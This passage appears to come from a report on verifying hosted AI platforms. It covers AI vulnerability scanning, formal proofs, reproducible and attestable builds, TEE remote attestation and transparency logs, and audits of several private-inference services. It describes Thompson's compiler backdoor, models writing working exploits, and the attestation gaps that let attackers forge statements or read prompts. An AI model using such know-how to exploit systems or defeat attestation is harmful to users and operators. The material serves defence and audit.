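By 2026, AI models could do much of this searching. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used one of the company's models to look for unknown vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, identifies a possible fault and runs the program to test for it. Another copy reads the resulting reports and filters out minor problems. The method needs a program that runs, so it works less well on a partial release.

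A thousand runs of the model on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old fault that let an attacker crash machines remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that researchers have tested heavily with random files, cost about $10,000. The vulnerabilities the model found there include one from 2010 that every earlier reviewer and automated test had missed, though Carlini and colleagues didn't consider it critical. The model also found a 17-year-old fault in FreeBSD, another operating system, that gave an outsider complete control of certain servers. The OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches cost far less than the estimate for human reading, but they don't guarantee that the model has understood every line.

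These faults went unfound for so long in some of the most closely examined projects in the world, which is evidence against Linus's law for the period before such models existed. Far fewer people have read the code of a new AI platform.

Finding candidate faults is now easier than confirming and fixing them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. By April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found by then. Even if the fix is obvious to someone once enough people look at a problem, as Raymond expected, somebody still has to check the report, write the fix and release it.

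Sources differ on how far to trust the models' own severity ratings. Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, according to Carlini and colleagues. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a severity mismatch in 14 of 27 findings, 13 of them overstated. Severity depends partly on how people deploy a program, which is hard to determine from the source code. A long list of "critical" AI findings is therefore a reason to investigate a platform but a poor basis for ranking it against another.

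The models' results are most reliable for memory errors, because a standard tool can confirm automatically that the program has misused its memory. Logic bugs are harder, because the program runs normally but breaks a rule, such as one that only authorised people may log in. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) describes tests of four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, of which the simplest worked best.

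Logic bugs matter a great deal on a hosted AI platform. A chatbot's server can store a conversation it should have deleted without crashing, so a reviewer, human or model, can recognise the fault only by knowing that the operator promised deletion. Operators who want a useful review should publish those promises in enough detail to compare with the code.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Formal verification aims to rule out violations of a stated property by proving mathematically that a program has it. This used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries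 and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The project began with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned the expected result of each test into a precise statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it. Nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning, because Rocq rejects any proof with an invalid step. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library.

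Because the proofs concern compiled programs, they also rule out crashes that a compiler introduces, which someone reading the source would be unlikely to spot. But they apply to single-threaded programs on RISC-V, a type of processor that few cloud servers use, and they rely on a model of how Linux behaves. They also don't rule out other kinds of bugs, such as a library returning a wrong answer. And a proof that a logging library never crashes would still hold if the server secretly logged every conversation.

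Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells such analysis, so they have an interest in experts being needed, but the point is sound. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had a model write a formal description of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. Users of a hosted platform might value a proof that the server never writes a message to permanent storage, but the October proofs do not address any property of that kind.

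### Attackers read the same code

Attackers can also search open code for faults, and the appointment scheduling service Cal.com closed its code in 2026 for this reason. It had been open source for five years when its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet announced the change on 14 April. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet argues that finding a way into an application used to take a skilled hacker a lot of time, whereas anyone can now point an AI at public code and scan it systematically. He compares open source to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". The company kept a separate open version, Cal.diy, for hobbyists.

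The danger Pumfleet describes is real. According to the blog WhyOps, Gecko Security used an AI tool in January to find critical faults in Cal.com's hosted service, including one that allowed complete account takeover. Pumfleet's own example, a 27-year-old vulnerability in "the BSD kernel" for which AI produced working exploits within hours, seems to merge two of Anthropic's findings. The 27-year-old fault was in OpenBSD and could crash machines. The fault for which the model wrote a full exploit, after several hours, was a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD.

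Discourse (2026), which makes and hosts forum software, replied that it would keep its code open, as it has for 13 years. According to daily.dev's summary, co-founder Sam Saffron argues that closing the code mainly reduces the number of defenders, since attackers can still probe the running service and the code it sends to users' browsers. Discourse runs AI scanners for several days in every release cycle and has agents confirm each finding with a failing test before a person looks at it. Saffron also suspects that Cal.com's real motives were commercial. It's FOSS objects that Pumfleet treats AI purely as an attacker's tool, and FOSS Force calls Cal.com's decision "security through obscurity", which Kerckhoffs warned against.

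That last charge is a little unfair. A company can follow Kerckhoffs's rule that a system must remain safe if its design becomes known, and still keep its code private to slow attackers down. Carlini and colleagues show that secrecy offers limited protection to programs people can download, because their model reconstructed source code from closed programs and found vulnerabilities in closed browsers and operating systems. But a hosted platform's server program never leaves the operator's machines, so attackers have no copy to work from, and closing the code probably does make an attack harder.

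Cal.com can still scan its private code with the same AI tools that outsiders would use, but it loses the variety of many outsiders running different tools. Pumfleet complains that each AI security product finds different vulnerabilities, which is a good argument for letting many people run many products. Anthropic also offers a free scanning service, but it is for open-source projects. Whether closing the code makes a service safer overall depends on how much its operator spends on security, and an operator that relied on volunteers to find faults has the most to lose.

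Cal.com's argument also concerns outside attackers, not the operator's own honesty. A private scan may find a missing password check, but an operator that deliberately copies users' messages won't disclose it. Even before April, the public code gave Cal.com's users only a weak check on the operator. Pumfleet acknowledges that the production code had already diverged significantly from the public version, with major rewrites of how it handled logins and data.

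The case for some secrecy is strongest in the days around a fix, because a public fix shows attackers where the fault was before many owners have installed it. Carlini and colleagues gave their model a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write working attacks, and more than half of its attempts succeeded. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now turn even small public clues into attacks, so the traditional period of silence before an announcement gives less protection than it did and projects must release fixes faster.

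The operator of a hosted platform can repair its own servers before it publishes a security fix. This protects the platform's users, but anyone running their own copy has to wait, and the public code differs from the code on the servers until the fix is published. A rule requiring publication can allow for this by limiting the delay to a set number of days and making the operator record when each fix went live.

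## Checking that the program was built from the published source

Reviewers read source code, but a server runs the program built from it. Whoever controls the build can add code that is not in the source the reviewers read. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers did this in 2020 to SolarWinds, which sells network management software. They broke into the company's build server and replaced a source file during the build. Nobody could have found the change by reading the repository, which was unaltered, and customers in industry and government installed the altered program as an update.

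### Thompson's compiler

A compiler can also corrupt a build on a server that nobody has broken into. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His attack had three steps:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that let him in as any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this.
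2. He added a second change, which took effect when the compiler compiled its own source code. It inserted both changes into the new compiler.
3. He compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler, and deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler was now clean. But the old compiler added the two changes to every new compiler, so every new login program still accepted the secret password. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

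Thompson's attack took only 99 lines of code and a 20-line script. He gave the original code to the programmer Russ Cox in 2023, and research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) shows all of it. Thompson had once let another Unix group at Bell Labs copy the altered compiler. The group became suspicious because a bug in the attack made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself. In Cox's run, without that bug, the altered compiler stayed at 12,918 bytes, while a clean one was 10,724 bytes. Comparing it with a clean copy would have exposed the attack immediately, and the usual defence today also compares builds.

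### A reproducible build, step by step

A reproducible build gives a bit-for-bit identical program whoever runs it, as long as they use the same source, tools and instructions. Getting there takes five steps:

1. **Fix the source version.** The operator names one exact commit. A version number may not be enough. Yan Li and colleagues, whose paper *VCAligner* appears in the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the technique, tried to match 2,984 Python packages to their commits. Relying on version labels failed for 15% of them.
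2. **Fix the tools and dependencies.** The operator records the exact version of the compiler and of every library. Debian, a large Linux distribution, keeps this record in a small file for each build, and a rebuilder uses the file to recreate the same environment.
3. **Remove whatever varies.** Developers replace the current time with a fixed date, sort lists of files and strip out details of the machine.
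4. **Build in two independent places.** Different organisations should run the builds on different machines, so that one intruder can't alter both.
5. **Compare the hashes.** If they match, neither build machine has added anything, unless both have the same fault.

Step 3 usually takes the most work. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on rebuilding Debian's packages, lists "timestamps" six times among the common causes of mismatch before getting to build paths. Most causes leave a recognisable pattern:

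| Cause | How it shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date or time of the build | Two builds on one machine, a minute apart, differ in a few bytes | Use one fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| Folder or file name | Each program contains the path where someone built it | Build in the same folder, or strip the path |
| File order | The contents are the same but in a different order | Sort the files first |
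| Time zone, user name or operating system version | Builds match on one machine and differ on another | Set the same value everywhere, or leave it out |
| Random numbers | Every build differs, even with the clock fixed | Fix the starting value, or change the tool |
| Signature made during the build | A block of bytes differs every time, along with everything that contains it | Sign after comparing, where possible |
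| Download during the build | Builds match this week and differ next month | Keep a copy of the downloaded file |

Signatures are the most awkward of these. Many signature methods need a fresh random number for each signature, and Hugenroth and colleagues warn that making that number predictable can leak the private key. A phone maker that signs one component and then packs it inside another can't easily move the signature to the end.

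### A worked example

Suppose an operator publishes commit 4e19 of its server code and says the resulting program has the hash a7c2 (real hashes are much longer). A university rebuilds the program and also gets a7c2. A security firm follows the same instructions and gets 5d80.

The firm first confirms that it used the right commit and compiler. It builds again on the same machine and gets 5d80 again, so the clock and random numbers are unlikely causes. It then downloads the operator's program and compares the two files with diffoscope, a tool that unpacks files and shows where they differ. They differ only in a folder name, because the operator built in /build/server and the firm built in /home/mia/server. The firm rebuilds in /build/server, gets a7c2, and reports that the release is fine.

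A month later the operator publishes commit 81fb and a program with the hash c36d. This time the university and the firm both build a program with the hash 09ea. Because their hashes match each other but not the operator's, the problem is probably on the operator's side. When they compare the programs, they find that the operator's contains a function that sends data to an outside address, which is not in commit 81fb. The two rebuilders save both programs, publish the hashes and ask the operator for its build record. The operator may have built from the wrong commit by accident, or somebody may have tampered with its build server. Until the operator explains the difference, users should treat c36d as unreviewed, because the experts who read commit 81fb reviewed a different program.

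The firm could diagnose both mismatches only because it could download the operator's program, which outsiders normally can't do with a hosted platform. If the operator publishes only a hash, outsiders can tell that their build differs but not how. It would help to require the operator to deposit a copy of each build with someone outside its control, as Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest. A requirement to publish code should include a similar rule.

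Matching hashes don't rule out Thompson's attack, because two rebuilders with the same altered compiler would produce the same altered program. Diverse double-compiling guards against this by building the compiler itself in two ways. A checker first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler. The resulting compiler will differ from the suspect in its bytes but should behave identically. The checker then compiles the same source with the suspect and with the new compiler, and the two outputs should match exactly. If they do, either the suspect and the second compiler are both clean or they both contain the same backdoor, which is far less likely when they have independent origins, according to research!rsc.

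Comparing builds also does not catch unintentional errors. The compiler bug that affected Claude's answers in 2025 would probably have produced the same faulty program on every machine that used that compiler.

### How often rebuilding works

Debian has the best record of any large distribution with long-running published figures. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), 24% of the Debian packages tested were reproducible in 2013 and 67% in January 2014. There are now two sets of figures, which measure different things.

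The older test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In May 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 35,675 of 37,469 source packages (95.2%) in Debian's next release, forky, as reproducible. The newer test tries to recreate the files that Debian distributes. Levsen gives success rates of 97.2% for forky on ordinary PC processors and 95.6% for the current release, trixie. The rate for trixie's security updates was lower, at 82.7%, but only 15 source packages caused the failures. According to the May report of Reproducible Builds (2026), the newer test matters more because only a comparison with the distributed file can show whether someone has compromised Debian's build servers.

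Debian's release team has since announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, as well as existing ones that stop being reproducible. Exceptions are possible, and older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now. On one machine in Levsen's talk, about 97% of the 2,268 installed packages were reproducible, but 60 were not.

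The figures are much lower for Python, the language used for much AI software. *No Snake Oil*, a paper by Jens Dietrich and colleagues that Reproducible Builds summarises, studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main Python package index. Only 15.4% of rebuilds with one automated tool and 19.1% with another were identical to the published package. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences it can classify as harmless. Among rebuilds that had used equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% respectively. This is useful evidence, but anyone who relies on it must also trust the program's rules for what counts as harmless.

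Part of the problem is that Python has no agreed procedure for reproducible builds. In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) argues that the Python community could define one that requires no extra work from package publishers. He adds that just recording the tools used in a build would help, since users could then find every package built with a compromised tool.

Container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, are reproducible even less often. Oreofe Solarin tested 2,000 GitHub repositories that had instructions for building one. According to the February report of Reproducible Builds (2026), only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images, about 30, were identical on a second build. Changing the build settings raised that share to 21.3%. These were ordinary projects, not AI servers, and most of their developers had probably never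 tried to make them reproducible. Debian's figures follow more than ten years of work, so the low rates for containers reflect current habits more than a technical limit.

No one seems to have published a reproducibility rate for GPU code, the part of an inference engine that runs on graphics processors. The little evidence available is about individual faults. *free software activities in september 2025* (2025) mentions a patch for a reproducibility problem in llama.cpp, a program that runs language models, but one patch doesn't show how common such problems are. A buyer should therefore ask an AI operator to demonstrate a reproducible build and not assume that Debian's success carries over.

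A build can also stop being reproducible over time. Denise Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app catalogue F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. They built 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed overall. Most build failures were caused by dependencies that had disappeared. An auditor investigating a chatbot's conduct a year later could face the same problem unless the operator has archived everything used in the build.

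### Attestable builds

Hugenroth and colleagues, at Cambridge and Linz, propose a method that doesn't need identical results. The build takes place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator can't read or alter what runs there. The hardware then vouches for the result:

1. The build service starts a new TEE from a public image, which contains the operating system, the compiler and a small control program. The hardware records the image's hash, known as its measurement.
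2. The control program opens a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the TEE, which downloads the source and the build instructions.
3. The sandbox calculates the hash of the source and reports it. The control program accepts this report only once, before any of the downloaded code runs.
4. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished program.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing all three hashes. The service publishes it with the program and enters it in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can secretly rewrite.

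For the first release in the worked example, the statement might be that image 77d0 turned source 4e19 into program a7c2. A user's software can check its signature almost instantly, without rebuilding anything. The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because build instructions can run any command. If the control program accepted the source hash after the build, a malicious script could substitute the hash of a cleaner source.

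The researchers built eleven pieces of software with their prototype. Five were Debian packages that nobody had managed to make reproducible, including the text editor NeoVim. The others included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and a widely used encryption library. None needed changes to its source code, and connecting a project to the prototype typically took fewer than ten lines of configuration.

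The eleven builds took a total of 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server and 1 hour 34 minutes in the TEE, which the researchers report as a 14% increase. Clang's build time rose from 54 to 63 minutes, while NeoVim built slightly faster in the TEE, probably because the TEE kept all its files in memory. A more heavily protected sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62% more than on the ordinary server.

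These totals exclude the time to start each TEE, which averaged 42 seconds. Waiting for this in all eleven builds would add nearly 8 minutes and bring the overall increase to about 24%. The delay matters most for small programs, and a build service can avoid it by starting some TEEs in advance. Even with this delay, the increase seems minor for an operator that releases new server software once a week.

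Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues used TEEs to build several open-source projects, including Triton, a server for running AI models. The builds downloaded hundreds of packages and needed large machines, but the researchers had to change only a few lines of the build files.

### What the hardware maker must get right

An attestable build moves trust from the company that runs the build server to the company that makes the hardware. Users rely on the hardware maker to isolate the build and to protect the signing keys so that nobody can forge a statement. The prototype used Amazon's Nitro system on Amazon's cloud, so its users still have to trust Amazon as the hardware's designer, though not as the server's host. Hugenroth and colleagues knew of no successful attack on Nitro, but concede that this may be because researchers have less access to it than to other makers' chips.

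Researchers have broken the protections of some comparable systems, including AMD's. Many of those attacks steal secrets from a TEE, which doesn't matter here because the source code needn't be secret. To tamper with the program, an attacker has to change the build while it is running. The signed statement includes the version of the chip's built-in software, so if someone finds a flaw in that version, users can reject every program built on it and the operator can rebuild them.

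The compiler remains a weak point. If the public image contains Thompson's compiler, the program it builds will have a backdoor even though the hardware's signed statement is accurate. Hugenroth and colleagues therefore recommend making the first image with a reproducible build, starting from as little existing code as possible. Kettle, a similar system that André Arko and Amean Asad described in 2026, has a reproducible image for its TEE, so outsiders can rebuild the image and confirm its measurement.

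### Choosing between the two

| | Reproducible build | Attestable build |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Engineers remove every source of variation and keep new ones out | A few lines of configuration, suitable hardware and a somewhat longer build |
| Who must act | Independent rebuilders, for each release | The operator or its build service, after which users' software checks a signature |
| If the source is secret | Outsiders can't check anything | Outsiders can check which source hash went in, but can't read the source |
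| What users still trust | At least one rebuilder, and the compiler | The hardware maker, the build image and the compiler inside it |

A reproducible build protects users only if someone outside the operator rebuilds the program and compares the hashes. An operator can truthfully advertise a reproducible build even if nobody has done this, so a buyer should ask who rebuilds the program and where they publish their results. An attestable build doesn't depend on volunteers to rebuild it, so it is the more realistic choice for a platform with few outside followers.

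It also suits operators that keep part of their code private. An auditor could read the private source under a confidentiality agreement and publish its hash. Users could then check that the same hash appears in the signed statement for the program. They would have to trust the auditor's judgment that the code is sound, but not the operator's claim to have built the program from that code.

Operators can also combine the two methods. If a build is reproducible, a service can run it in TEEs from several makers, such as Intel, AMD and Arm, and compare the hashes of the results. If all the hashes match, users need only one of the makers to be trustworthy, and they don't have to know which one. Hugenroth and colleagues describe this arrangement but tested their prototype only on Amazon's hardware. Combining the methods still requires the work of making the build reproducible, so it makes most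 sense for small, critical components, such as the image that all the other builds depend on.

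## Checking that the server runs that program

In the worked example, two outside rebuilders confirmed that source 4e19 produces program a7c2. The operator's customer still can't tell whether the server answering her messages runs a7c2. Remote attestation is the usual way to find out. The operator runs the AI service inside a TEE, the same kind of isolated environment that Hugenroth and colleagues used for builds, and the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded.

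### The exchange, step by step

Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, explains in its documentation that the chip maker builds secret key material into each processor. The whole method assumes that nobody can extract it, so that a signature from that key must come from a genuine chip. The exchange then has six steps:

1. **Measure.** When the server starts, the hardware calculates the hash of the software it loads. This hash is the measurement.
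2. **Create keys.** Software inside the TEE generates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone may have the public key, which encrypts messages. The private key, which decrypts them, stays in memory that the operator can't read.
3. **Challenge.** The client (the user's app) sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. **Sign.** The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
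5. **Check.** The client checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the nonce is the one it just sent, and that the measurement matches a published one.
6. **Send.** Only now does the client encrypt the user's data with that public key and send it.

If the client picked the number 5519, the statement might read "measurement a7c2, number 5519, key 3b0e". A server running an altered program that copied every message into a database would have a different measurement, and the client would stop before sending anything.

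In practice, the measurement has to cover much more than one program. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a chain of checks. An AMD processor hashes only the firmware, the core of the operating system and a small startup image. The startup image contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the file system against it. Software in that file system then checks the application and adds the result to the signed statement.

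### What each check prevents

| If the client doesn't check | An attacker can |
|---|---|
| The chip maker's signature | Invent a statement on an ordinary computer with no TEE |
| The nonce | Reuse a genuine statement from months ago |
| The public key | Pass on a genuine statement, substitute their own key and read everything |
| The measurement | Run any program they like inside a genuine TEE |
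| The version of the chip's built-in software | Use an old version with a known flaw |

The client needs to check the server before it sends the user's data. If it checks afterwards, it can report a problem but can't get the data back.

Some of these gaps have turned up in a real system. WhatsApp uses TEEs for features such as message summaries, so that Meta can run a model on people's messages without being able to read them. The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the service before launch. Its report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), lists 28 issues from twelve weeks of work, eight of them high severity.

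Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains the worst flaws. The signed statement originally contained no nonce. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its statement and keys, then set up a fake server anywhere that WhatsApp clients would have trusted indefinitely. Meta now ties each statement to a single connection. The client also accepted whatever version number the AMD firmware reported, so a compromised old version could have reported a newer number. The client now checks the number against a certificate that AMD has signed.

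Two more faults involved data that the server loaded without measuring. An insider at Meta could have used a configuration file to make the server load malicious code as it started. Whoever controlled the host machine could have described fake hardware devices to the TEE and given them access to its protected memory. In both cases, the measurement would still have matched the published one. An auditor therefore has to read the code that the measurement covers and also look for whatever it leaves out.

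Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It did not fix eight less serious ones, and explained why. Trail of Bits thinks other companies are likely to make the same mistakes, and recommends testing how a system responds when a component misbehaves.

### Bringing in the graphics processor

Large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that most earlier systems of this kind protected only the main processor. In those systems, a prompt would lose its protection on its way to the model.

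In Meta's system, the user's phone checks the GPU only indirectly. As the server starts, the TEE on the main processor gets a signed report from the GPU and compares it with reference values from Nvidia, the GPU's maker. If they don't match, the server shuts down; otherwise, the two chips set up an encrypted channel. The phone verifies the software that performs this check, which implies that a server running that software has a genuine GPU in the right mode.

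The GPU's protection is weaker in places. Meta acknowledges that the Nvidia H100 doesn't encrypt its main memory. When several H100s run one model together, the links between them carry unencrypted data. Meta argues that these links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for tapping them. That argument is reasonable for now, but it could stop being true. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links, and Meta says it is evaluating them.

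### Transparency logs

For step 5, the client needs the expected measurement. It can't rely on the operator alone for this, because the operator might give auditors one value and a chosen user another.

A transparency log prevents this by giving everyone the same list. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe a code transparency service, to which the operator submits a signed entry containing the new program's hash. The service checks the entry against its rules, adds it to the log and returns a receipt. The client refuses to connect unless the server presents both this receipt and the chip's statement. To give one person a different version, the operator would therefore have to sign a public entry for it.

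The receipt is short because of a structure called a Merkle tree. The service hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs the root. To confirm that an entry is in the tree, a client needs only one neighbouring hash from each level:

8 entries = 2³, so 3 hashes

1,048,576 entries = 2²⁰, so 20 hashes

Changing any old entry would change the root, and the service has already signed the earlier roots. A dishonest log keeper could maintain two histories and show them to different people, but anyone who obtained a signed receipt from each history could prove the fraud, because the receipts would contradict each other.

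A server could also run an old version of the program that has a valid receipt but a known security hole. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest either letting log entries expire or requiring a recent receipt, which could show, for example, that a program registered three months ago was still the latest version yesterday. Meta lets entries for its basic server image expire after some weeks and publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours.

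The certificates that identify websites are a good precedent for logging AI server programs publicly. Public logs have recorded more than 10 billion certificates, according to Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, and some issuers that broke the rules have lost their recognition. The threat of losing recognition works because people read those logs, so a log of AI server programs would deter very little if nobody examined it.

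Apple and Meta also make it hard to target a particular user. Apple sends requests through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address, and authorises them with a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. The device encrypts each request for a small group of servers. Apple's load balancer picks these servers without any information that identifies the user. An attacker who took over one server could read a small share of all requests but couldn't direct a particular person's requests to it.

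### Apple, Tinfoil, Meta and Google

| Service | What outsiders can inspect | Where the expected measurement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Every production program, and source for selected parts | Apple's public log |
| Tinfoil | Source for all the code in the TEE | Sigstore, a public log that the Linux Foundation manages |
| Meta's Private Processing | Programs, for eligible researchers | A log that Cloudflare keeps |
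| Google's Private AI Compute | A technical brief and a summary of an outside review | Google's internal reference values |

An iPhone or Mac sends data only to a Private Cloud Compute server whose measurement appears in the public log. Apple promises to publish each program within 90 days of logging it or once a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. So people may at first be using a version that no outsider has examined. The log guarantees that researchers can examine it eventually, which is the same kind of deterrence that Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe.

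According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the server software on their own Macs, with minor changes, send requests to demonstration models and attach debugging tools. Andres Freund needed that sort of access to find the xz backdoor, and users of hosted services rarely have it. Apple's top reward for finding a flaw is $1 million, for an attack that lets an outsider run any code with any privileges. Getting a server to run code that the attestation doesn't cover earns up to $100,000.

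Tinfoil publishes all the code that runs in its TEEs. GitHub's machines build each version and record its measurement in Sigstore. At every connection, the customer's software compares that record with the measurement the chip reports. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the Sigstore record shows which program GitHub built, but not that the program matches the source. Tinfoil therefore also makes the server image reproducible, so that auditors can rebuild it.

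A Tinfoil request passes through more than one TEE. The customer's software checks a router, which has to read the request to choose a model server. The router then checks that server in the same way. The router's code lists the trusted repository for each model, so Tinfoil can't switch to another repository without releasing a new version of the router, which would appear in the log. Some of the newer checks, including a seven-day limit on the age of freshness evidence, were still in beta in late 2026. Tinfoil keeps evidence for later audits in public logs but offers no supported tool for reconstructing what ran on a past date.

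Meta sorts what it logs into auditable and private items. Researchers can obtain the programs, though sometimes only after about 90 days if a security fix is still confidential. Meta keeps the models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes, so outsiders can see when a prompt changes but cannot read it. Cloudflare's log is a simple list rather than a Merkle tree, so auditors depend more on Cloudflare to keep it honestly. WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record the attestation details for their own requests. Few people will read them, but a researcher could collect reports from many users and look for a server version that only some received.

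Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs. It says that its hardened TPU platform has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", though its technical brief doesn't describe the TPUs as TEEs. Google also says that administrators can't get into the programs running there and that the machines attest to one another. According to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025), the main processors use an AMD-based TEE, and Google checks each machine against internal reference values. If those values stay internal, outsiders can't make the comparison themselves.

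NCC Group (2025), a security company that Google hired, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system. The review did not cover the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. An outside review on that scale is useful, but it covers only the versions that the reviewers saw, so a user can't tell from it what is running today. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, compares private AI clouds and concludes that users can't fully verify any of them and must still place considerable trust in the provider.

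### What source code adds to published programs

A published program shows what is running more directly than published source code does. Apple's log contains the hash of the file that researchers can download, so nobody has to verify how that file was built. With source code, somebody must rebuild the program or check an attestable build before drawing any certain conclusion about the server from the code.

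Source code is much easier to review than compiled code, however. Compilation strips out the comments and most of the names that explain what a program is for, and a small change in the source can alter large parts of the compiled file. AI models have narrowed this gap. The model that Carlini and colleagues tested could reconstruct source code from closed-source programs. Even so, a reviewer who wants to know whether a server ever writes a message to disk will usually find out faster from the original source.

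Apple has published useful parts of the source code, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that refuses unlisted servers, and the filter that limits what a server may log. But Apple chose which parts to publish, and a researcher who suspects some other part has to work from the compiled program. None of the published code is open source, because the licence permits analysis only for limited uses.

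Outsiders need a reliable way to match the program on a server to its source code. One of the eight serious findings in the WhatsApp review was that outsiders couldn't reproduce Meta's server images. In April 2026 Trail of Bits reported that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

Someone writing a requirement should therefore ask first for every production program and a public log of their measurements, because these can be checked directly against what the server runs. Source code with a reproducible or attestable build makes review easier and lets more people take part. Without attestation, source code leaves customers in the same position as X's users, who can read the repository but can't tell whether X runs it.

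### Venice, Phala and NEAR AI

Smaller providers sell attestation as their main advantage, and volunteers have been checking their claims. Venice is an AI service that offers encrypted access to models, and Phala runs the TEEs behind it. Juraj Bednar, who maintains a program that encrypts prompts for Venice, spent a few days testing the arrangement in August 2026. The prompt travels encrypted to a Phala gateway, which decrypts it inside a TEE and passes it through a router to a machine with a GPU. Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, confirmed the attestations as far as the second machine. He also found serious limits:

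- The gateway ran a development image of dstack, an open-source framework for running applications in TEEs.
- It built its code at startup, partly from stored files, so the hardware had not measured the exact program that ran.
- Someone might have added a root SSH key, which lets its holder log in with complete control. The attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone did.
- The settings allowed public logs and error messages that could contain fragments of failed requests.
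- On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of its check on the next machine but didn't have to stop if the check failed.
- The model-serving software, like the weights, was outside the measurement.

The possible root key is the most worrying item, because anyone with such a key could read prompts while every check on the customer's side still passed. Building code at startup also undermines the measurement, because the hash then identifies the build instructions and not the program they produced. Bednar still thinks the arrangement gives customers substantially more evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs. That seems fair for the parts he could verify, though the term "private inference" suggests much more than he could verify.

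Three months later, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) described another flaw in Venice's encryption. A researcher known as KTibow had noticed that the key for encrypting the model's answer was sent outside the protected part of the request. Venice's own servers, or an intruder on them, could have substituted another key and read the answers. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without finding the flaw. Miller had written one of those reviews, and Bednar had written two.

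In November Phala lost most of its business after a breach. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to different providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent none after 11 November. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. He thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. Another developer had already reported similar problems at Phala.

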